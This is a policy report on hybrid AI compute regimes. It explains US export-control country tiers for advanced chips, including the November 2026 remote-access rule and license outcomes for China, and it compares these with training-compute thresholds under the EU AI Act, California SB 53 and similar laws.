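# Hybrid AI Compute Regimes: Country Tiers for Chips Combined with Universal Training-Compute Limits

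## What a hybrid regime is and what it is for

A hybrid AI compute regime governs artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs, using two layers of rules. The first sorts buyers of advanced chips by country, so that companies from some countries can buy freely while others need a government's permission. The second applies, regardless of nationality, to any training run (the long calculation that produces an AI model) above a set size. Anyone who conducts such a run takes on legal duties, and under some proposals would have to stop.

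Suppose an American, a Malaysian and a Chinese company each plan to carry out the same training run in new data centers in Malaysia. The run needs 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the figure that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

Under country tiers, the companies face different rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers these export controls, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. Under that rule, a supplier can ship the chips to the American company without a license. The supplier only has to file reports, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The same shipment to the Malaysian company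 needs a license, because the Bureau counts Malaysia among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk that chips end up with someone else. A shipment to the Chinese company needs a license in Malaysia and would need one in any other foreign country. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the Bureau had confirmed this for every firm that is headquartered in China or has a parent company headquartered there. The November rule extends the requirement to data centers that supply such firms remotely with large amounts of computing power, so renting does not avoid it.

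A universal threshold applies equally to all the companies. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the planned run is twenty times that size. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), these developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. Each company would have these duties if it offered its model in Europe, regardless of its nationality or where its chips were located.

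A hybrid regime applies both tests. In the loosest version, the tests apply independently. The American company gets its chips and must meet the safety duties, the Malaysian company has the same duties but must wait for a license, and the Chinese company can promise to meet every duty and still get no chips. Tighter versions make one test depend on the other. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified the way it regulates large training runs. The Malaysian company's order would then depend on how well Malaysia supervises such runs. Within each state, no developer, including the American company, could gather enough chips for a large run if it refused oversight. The Chinese company could qualify if China accepted the agency's safeguards. An official whose purpose is to keep chips out of Chinese hands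 would not want that outcome, and this conflict causes much of the difficulty of designing a hybrid regime.

### Why governments regulate computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for governments to control computing power, or "compute", rather than data, algorithms or finished models. Those three are easy to copy and send, whereas chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and inspectors can count. A frontier training run often needs thousands of chips in one large data center, which draws a great deal of electricity.

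Very few firms can make the chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. There are also few big users, and Belfield expects regulators to have to deal with 5 to 10 companies. If past trends continue, a training run in 2030 could reach 2 × 10^29 operations, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Belfield estimates that the data center would hold tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people.

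Regulators would rather act on what a model can do, but developers often learn that only after they have trained it. They know the size of a training run in advance, so Belfield treats it as a stand-in for capability and risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) offers some support for this, citing analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard benchmarks.

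That figure overstates how well compute predicts danger, because standard benchmarks measure general ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no finding in machine-learning research shows models above 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), national security officials saw that compute is a bottleneck for frontier research and came to treat it as a measure of weaponization risk. They did so easily because export agencies already knew how to write thresholds, license shipments and audit facilities. This plausibly explains why compute thresholds are popular, but not whether they are useful. They are at least enforceable, because an agency can count compute. Even *Beyond Training* (2026), which is largely about what thresholds miss, keeps them as a first screen for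 models that may deserve a closer look.

### What the rules count

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures how much arithmetic a training run takes, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. Regulators have used both. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for developers. It set another for companies that rent out computing power, which applied to clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP/s with fast networking between the chips. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, though real clusters work below full speed and take longer.

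"FLOPs" can mean either total operations or operations per second, which can lead to mistakes. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as covering models that need more than 10^26 operations "per second" to train, but the bill counted total operations.

During training, a developer runs data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Sastry and colleagues call training the most compute-intensive part of AI development. The weights are saved as a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model without owning the chips that trained it, which limits what any chip control can achieve.

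Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to answer a question. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a company can run many copies of a model at once. Developers have also found that a model often does better if it computes for longer before answering, a shift that Ball and Ramakrishnan date to OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so a country tier restricts both, while a training-compute threshold covers only training. *Beyond Training* compared the thresholds in several legal instruments and found that none addresses inference.

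### Controlling an actor and controlling an activity

The University of Washington's *Export License* defines an export license as an agency's documented permission to export particular goods, in specific quantities or values, to a particular destination or foreign national. A license requirement allows the exports that officials approve, so its effect depends largely on how they review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from a refusal that the applicant has to overcome, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* kept the license requirement for exports of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China and Macau, but moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on certain conditions.

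Country tiers are an actor-based control, which depends on who someone is, while training-compute thresholds are activity-based and depend on what someone does. Each covers cases that the other misses. Country tiers do not apply to an American company that trains a dangerous model in Texas on chips that never left the country, yet they require a Chinese company to get a license for advanced chips even if it wants them for weather forecasting. A threshold covers the Texas training run if it is large enough and leaves the weather forecasters alone, but it misses a military laboratory that trains a modest model for choosing targets.

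Actual rules often mix the two kinds of test. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters establish what they are sending, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The November 2026 rule on remote access is about actors, since it depends on where a customer is headquartered, but it makes an exception for an activity, commercial recommender systems. Online shops and social media companies use this software to choose what to show people, and the Bureau exempts it on the grounds that it does not pose the same threat to national security.

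An actor-based control also doesn't have to depend on nationality. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover the large companies that build frontier models, with a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research or compute. They object to training-compute thresholds because models change faster than the definitions can keep up, while the companies stay recognizable. Such a rule would apply to organizations, as a country tier does, but regardless of their nationality, as with a universal threshold.

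### Denial and risk reduction

Governments and researchers who propose to control compute have two different aims. One is strategic denial, which means keeping a rival state from gaining military or economic power through AI. The preamble to the November 2026 rule says its purpose is to prevent "certain foreign actors" from using computing power based on US technology to threaten US national security and foreign policy interests. The uses that worry the Bureau include weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Morrison Foerster describe a broader effort since October 2022 to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for both military and civilian AI. Denial succeeds if the rival ends up with less computing power than it would otherwise have had, regardless of how safe AI models are.

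The other aim is risk reduction, which means preventing catastrophic harm from AI, whoever builds it. Such harm could come, for example, from AI that helps with biological or cyber weapons, or from humans losing control of an AI system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses chip control in terms of this aim. Its research questions cover where the world's AI compute is, how many chips an authority could not quickly find and start monitoring, and how much compute a dangerous activity requires. For risk reduction, an unmonitored cluster in a friendly country is the same kind of problem as one in a hostile country.

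The aims coincide for some actors, such as terrorist groups, because denying them chips makes them weaker enemies and less able to cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, tracking their location and keeping them from rogue actors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and places export controls inside a worldwide safety regime. An international council would set the terms, and national agencies would grant or refuse licenses according to the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity. The limits would reflect safety, geopolitics and development needs. The hard part is how officials should choose when those considerations conflict.

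The two aims conflict most plainly over a capable rival state. To deny China computing power, the US has to exclude Chinese companies whatever they promise about safety. To reduce the risk from Chinese training runs, it needs China to test its models, report its runs or admit inspectors. The obvious thing to offer in return is access to chips, which Belfield calls a key incentive for joining each of the institutions he proposes, but the US can't offer chips it has resolved to withhold. The aims also conflict at home, because wanting to stay ahead of a rival gives the US no reason to slow down its own developers and may give it a reason to hurry them.

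The amount of compute that matters to an army may also differ from the amount at which a model could cause a catastrophe. A hybrid regime may therefore need different tiers and thresholds for denial and for risk reduction.

### The two layers in December 2026

Most universal compute thresholds in force trigger reports or safety duties, so "limit" is a misleading word for them. A company that crosses the EU's threshold, for example, may go on training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares a quantity, such as the FLOP used in training, with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Caps, which would forbid or halt a training run, exist mainly in proposals. Ansari's *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes one as a tamper-proof mechanism that stops the computation at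 a preset number of operations. The existing duties rest largely on trust. Ansari reviewed the approaches of the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

The two layers also sit mostly in separate laws. The country tiers are part of US export regulations, while the thresholds are in the EU's AI Act and in US state laws such as California's SB 53. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. One US regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, combined the layers. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors and giving access to those who accepted safety and security measures. The government never enforced the rule, and the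 Bureau rescinded it in November 2026. For now, the Malaysian company's supplier would apply to the US government for the chips, and the company would answer to the EU for the model, under laws that aren't linked.

Recent US documents use "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". President Trump ordered the change on September 29, 2026, in Executive Order 14434, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The November rule therefore calls AI chips "advanced SI semiconductors", and the accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also uses "SI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence"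 for machines that far surpass people, but the US rules do not use the term in that sense.

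## Country tiers: who may buy or rent advanced chips

Before sending AI chips abroad, an exporter has to establish how powerful they are, which country they are going to and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based. Since November 19, 2026, it has also mattered who will use the chips remotely. These facts determine whether the exporter needs a license from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, and how willing officials will be to grant one.

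### Which chips need a license

The main legal measure of a chip's power is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the chip's theoretical maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits each number has). Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer gains little by quoting the speed at a different precision.

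The original controls of October 2022 applied only to chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market that did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange condition, making a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself to bring a chip under control. The rule took effect on November 16, 2023, according to the National Law Review (2023).

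If the limit had applied only to each chip's performance, buyers could have combined many smaller chips that each stayed below it. The 2023 rule therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the top category if its density is at least 5.92. A lower category covers weaker data center chips, which have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

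The H200, with a density of about 19, far exceeds all of these limits. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under them, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which helps when a company runs a finished model for its users and which neither TPP nor performance density measures. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and the Bureau's later rule for China sets a separate limit on memory.

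### Where the chip is going and who owns the buyer

US export rules group countries by the government's concerns about them. Group D:1 is for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes, and a country can be in several groups at once. D:5 has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The 2023 rule required a license to send advanced chips to countries in any of these groups, except a few close US partners. It therefore covered countries under no arms embargo, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

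The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the license requirement to the whole world. The November 2026 rule went back to the three groups and added five countries, as Morrison Foerster explains. A Japanese company can therefore still buy H200s for its own use in Japan without a license.

Under the 2023 rule, an exporter needs a license to ship advanced chips to any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. (The rules name Macau separately because it is not in D:5.) Without this headquarters test, a Chinese company could avoid the restrictions by setting up a subsidiary in Japan and having the chips delivered there.

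The headquarters test doesn't help much when a company based elsewhere buys chips for Chinese customers. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) puts the value of the chips that Megaspeed allegedly funneled to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries at over $7.5 billion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. If the suspicion is right, an exporter who checked only the buyer's headquarters would have found a Singaporean company and no reason to apply for a license.

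### The January 2026 rule for China

When an exporter does need a license, the regulations usually specify how officials should review the application. Under the most lenient policy, a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Advanced chips for China faced the opposite, a presumption of denial, until January 15, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved some of them to case-by-case review.

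To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth, the speed at which it can exchange data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both ceilings and AMD's MI325X is just below them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are far above them, with a TPP of around 36,000 for the B200. The chip must also have been on sale in the US when the rule came out, so a manufacturer can't design a new chip to fit the ceilings, as Nvidia did with the H20.

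The exporter must also certify that the sale meets several other conditions. Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve Americans. An independent laboratory headquartered in the US must test samples from every shipment on American soil to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The buyer must have physical security and screen its customers, and the chips must not go to military or intelligence users or serve weapons programs.

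Some conditions also cover renting. The exporter must give the Bureau a list of remote customers who will use the chips from within China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the Bureau's agreement to pass model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application. This second condition is unusual for a chip license because it covers model weights as well as hardware.

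The rule also limits the total processing performance of each product exported to China and Macau to half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the US. If US customers had bought a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. Because the limit rises with US purchases, it is meant to keep China behind the US and does not hold China below any fixed level of computing power. That suits strategic denial, which depends on the gap between rivals, but it would make little sense as a way to prevent catastrophes, since a training run in China does not become less dangerous when American companies buy more chips.

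Together, the certifications cover American supply, security, military use and the accuracy of the chip's specifications, but they do not require a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous abilities or report its training runs to anyone. Officials could ask for such promises during case-by-case review, but the January rule does not require them to.

The relaxation applies only to exports from the US to buyers in China and Macau. Shipments to China from a third country, or to Chinese companies elsewhere, still face a presumption of denial. On paper, Tencent has a better chance of obtaining H200s for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia. This is an odd result for a policy of denial, because US officials could presumably inspect the Malaysian data center more easily.

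### What became of the licenses

The Bureau approved many chips, but very few seem to have arrived. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released license records covering the six months up to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the Bureau had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell to China. Nvidia had permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell the same number to each of several other buyers, including subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The tables, dated May 11, list all these transactions as "Approved, not shipped."

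Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told the same committee in July that "very few" chips had shipped under the licenses and called the quantity trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then about ten Chinese firms had approval to buy. Three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so the staff may not have been the obstacle to shipments.

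Part of the explanation is that Beijing has its own license requirements. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent, on the condition that most of each company's allowance stay outside the mainland. This condition is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which favors buyers in China and keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad. James also reports that Chinese chipmakers had largely taken over the market in the meantime. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that by November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licenses.

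The January rule is still in force, but it has had little effect on how much American computing power is in China. It has still caused political trouble. The committee pointed out that some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the US Department of War's list of Chinese military companies. The rule's ban on military users has its own legal definition, and a company can evidently be on that list and still get a license.

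### Why rented chips escaped control

Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reports that some Chinese companies got around restrictions on buying the best chips by renting them to train AI models. Until November 2026, this was generally lawful if the data center was outside China and belonged to someone else.

US export law regulates the movement of items. Shipping a chip from California to Johor is an export. If someone in Shanghai logs in to that chip and trains a model on it, the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only a service. In January 2009, the Bureau concluded in an advisory opinion (a written answer on how it reads its own regulations) that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. It confirmed this view in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access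 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes similar opinions on software, under which a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the customer could not download it or obtain its code.

These opinions date from a time when few people thought of rented computing as a strategic good. They left a serious gap once the government started to control chips because of the models that people could train with them. Renting a chip is nearly as good as owning it for training, because the customer keeps the model weights when the rental ends, and those weights are what the government was trying to keep out of reach.

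### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security regulates the rental of computing power by restricting chip exports, and still doesn't treat the rental itself as an export. An exporter now needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:5 country or Macau. Lawyers call this an end-use control because it depends on how an item will be used as well as where it goes. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by declining to ask. The Bureau also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau.

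A large amount means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Suppose a Japanese operator owns 2,000 H200s, which it bought without needing a license, and rents 500 of them to a Chinese AI company. Those 500 total about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the Chinese company later wants 800, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a license, even though no chips will move. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule treats such a change of use as a transfer within the country. The rule applies to whoever has the chips at the time, whether or not they took part in the original sale.

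An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several linked buildings, because the Bureau adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The Bureau counts unlinked facilities separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them exceeding the threshold. These chips would be useful for experiments or for serving a finished model. But a single large training run needs chips that constantly exchange data, and connecting the sites for that purpose might well turn them into linked data centers.

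The rule also disallows the de minimis exemption, which equipment manufacturers often rely on. Under that exemption, US export law normally doesn't control a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of it. Without the exemption, a server assembled abroad remains controlled because of the American chips inside it.

Officials will review applications case by case, another odd contrast with January. A Chinese company that wants to own H200s in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but a landlord that wants to rent it the same chips does not. The 75,000 Nvidia chips that the Bureau approved for Alibaba in China would come to about 1.2 billion TPP if they were H200s, a hundred times the amount at which renting abroad requires a license. The one good reason to treat overseas data centers more strictly is that they may hold Blackwell chips that no exporter can send to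 China. But the 12 million TPP threshold is the same for H200s and Blackwells.

The license requirement does not apply to computing power for commercial recommender systems. Large online retailers and social media firms would benefit most from this exemption, and several of them, including Alibaba and ByteDance, also train frontier models. The same chips can be used for both purposes. A switch from recommendations to model training could require a license as a change of use, but the operator would have to look closely at what its customers are running to notice the switch.

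**Existing services.** A data center that was already supplying more than the threshold to such companies before the rule came out has until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain a license. One that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". The threat therefore mainly concerns the next generation of chips. It should work better on operators that plan to keep expanding with American hardware than on those that already have all they need.

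The control still depends on an export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover chips that never left the US. The reasoning of the 2009 opinion still seems to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. Wiley concludes that the rule substantially narrows the Bureau's old position without overturning it.

The rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them manufactured elsewhere. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other firms, must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau has given them fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a place that faces a license requirement. Without this step, a company that could neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips could have ordered similar ones from a foreign factory.

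### Five new countries and an American exception

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is apparent. The Bureau says this is because the chips might be diverted to other buyers. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

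This requirement makes up for the weakness of the headquarters test in cases like Megaspeed's. An exporter may not be able to tell whether a Singaporean buyer is secretly buying for someone else, but it must now submit the sale to officials either way. Some evidence from the region supports the Bureau's concern. Indonesian officials who raided the offices of Megaspeed's subsidiary there found unused server racks without processors, which suggests that the chips were never installed. Ang reports that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking in November whether chips brought into the country had since left. This evidence doesn't show how common diversion is in the five countries compared with others, and a countrywide license requirement also delays every honest buyer there.

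As an exception, a shipment to one of the five countries needs no license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the US and the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly.

The exception covers only the license requirement for the five countries. An American company's nationality helps it obtain chips, but it still needs a license, like any other operator, to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer from a site in Malaysia.

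This arrangement gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors and Washington more influence over who uses the chips, because the government has more legal power over companies based in the US. The Bureau will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, a lower standing in the export control system and, for the companies involved, a place on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign parties.

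### The government's reasons and the early objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the remote-access control a "logical extension" of the rules for physical shipments. If the government believes that a Chinese company should not own a thousand advanced chips in Malaysia without permission, it's hard to see why the same company should be able to rent them there without permission. Anyone who rejects the November rule on principle would also have to object to the 2023 headquarters test.

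Most of the early objections are about how the government made the rule and how far it reaches. According to the Bureau's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a Bureau rule written by anyone else. The government also issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, though Commerce cited its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior comment.

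In the rule, the government makes claims about the legal status of older data centers that had already served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster considers these claims significant but contestable. Operators had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions and would have reason to worry if the government now held that some of this business had been unlawful all along. The firm also advises companies to comment on the 12,000,000 threshold and on how the Bureau adds up linked sites, since an operator with many locations may have to separate its Chinese customers from the rest.

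The governments concerned have mostly avoided confrontation. Singapore defended its reputation as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. A Thai vice minister said Thailand was prepared and did not want to be a hub for moving American goods on to China, while Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment in data centers. Chan reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad but was still assessing the consequences. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, about four weeks before existing data centers must have their licenses.

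## Training-compute thresholds that ignore nationality

Country tiers require an exporter to find out who will own or use the chips, while a training-compute threshold requires a developer to work out how many operations its own training run takes. Under EU law, the developer should estimate that number before the main run starts.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in its training data, it first makes a prediction. This takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model). Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple approximation:

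training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is a model with 3.8 billion parameters that learned from 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

One model with 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. That was nearly twice the compute used to train another, larger model. A limit on model size would therefore apply to the larger model first, even though it took less compute to train.

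The formula fits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts" that use only some of their parameters for each token, so using their total parameter count in the formula overestimates the training compute.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilization, that comes to about 10^23 operations. An outsider who knows which chips a company used, and for how long, can make the same calculation by guessing the utilization.

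The Commission accepts any method that the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30 percent. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25, the EU's main threshold, without doing anything wrong. This error matters only for runs close to a threshold, and it is small compared with the tenfold gap between the main thresholds in different laws.

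The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, while total processing performance depends on bit length. The two layers of a hybrid regime therefore measure computing power differently.

### What counts as training

Developers do much of their work on a model after pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data. If a threshold counted only that run, they could stay below it by moving compute to later stages. The EU therefore counts cumulative compute. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts as work on the same model, so fine-tuning (further training on more specialized data) can push a model over the threshold even after its release. California's SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

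In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights according to how well it did. The compute for those adjustments counts toward the EU's training-compute thresholds. The compute for the attempts probably counts too, since they are data that the model generates for its own training, and the Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

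Training compute excludes safety tests, failed experiments that only taught the researchers something, and the training of separate "reward models" that score a model's attempts. The most consequential exclusion involves distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The compute used to train the large model doesn't count toward the small one's total. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a model that it keeps to itself, then uses another 5 × 10^24 to distill it into a product. The product is below the EU's main threshold, although it owes much of its ability to a training run that used ten times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the product as a systemic risk if it became aware of it.

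Companies that modify someone else's model face a more lenient rule. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they can't know or estimate that figure, they can use a third of the legal threshold instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than few companies will ever use for fine-tuning.

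### The thresholds in law

The main laws use similar numbers, but they differ in what happens to a developer that exceeds them.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
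| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of training data | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 (presumption) | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Same dates; number unchanged |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report, report safety incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
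| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further criteria | Assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to incidents | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

**Executive Order 14110.** The lower threshold for biological models reflected a worry that a fairly small model trained on DNA or protein sequences could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. It was also the first threshold to matter in practice, since one known model appeared to exceed it when no publicly known model had reached 10^26. Ansari notes that the order's separate threshold for clusters applied to machines in one data center with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, whether or not they rented it out.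 The Commerce Department also proposed rules under the order for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

The EU uses the lower of its two compute thresholds to help identify general-purpose models. The Commission's criterion is training with more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model can meet this criterion and still not be general-purpose, for example if it used 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure because its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it didn't consider typical of the developers the law should cover.

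The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so notice of a planned run can be due before training begins. In the notice, the developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that figure.

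The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, for example, that its model is much less capable than would be expected from its training compute. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

High-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects this level to rise over time. So a company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2027 may have a reasonable case that the model is well behind the frontier. The rebuttal procedure could in effect raise the threshold one model at a time, though each developer would have to prove its own case.

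Many people would rather change the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, proposed regular reviews, and Ansari reports that it recommended 10^26. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold is still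 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

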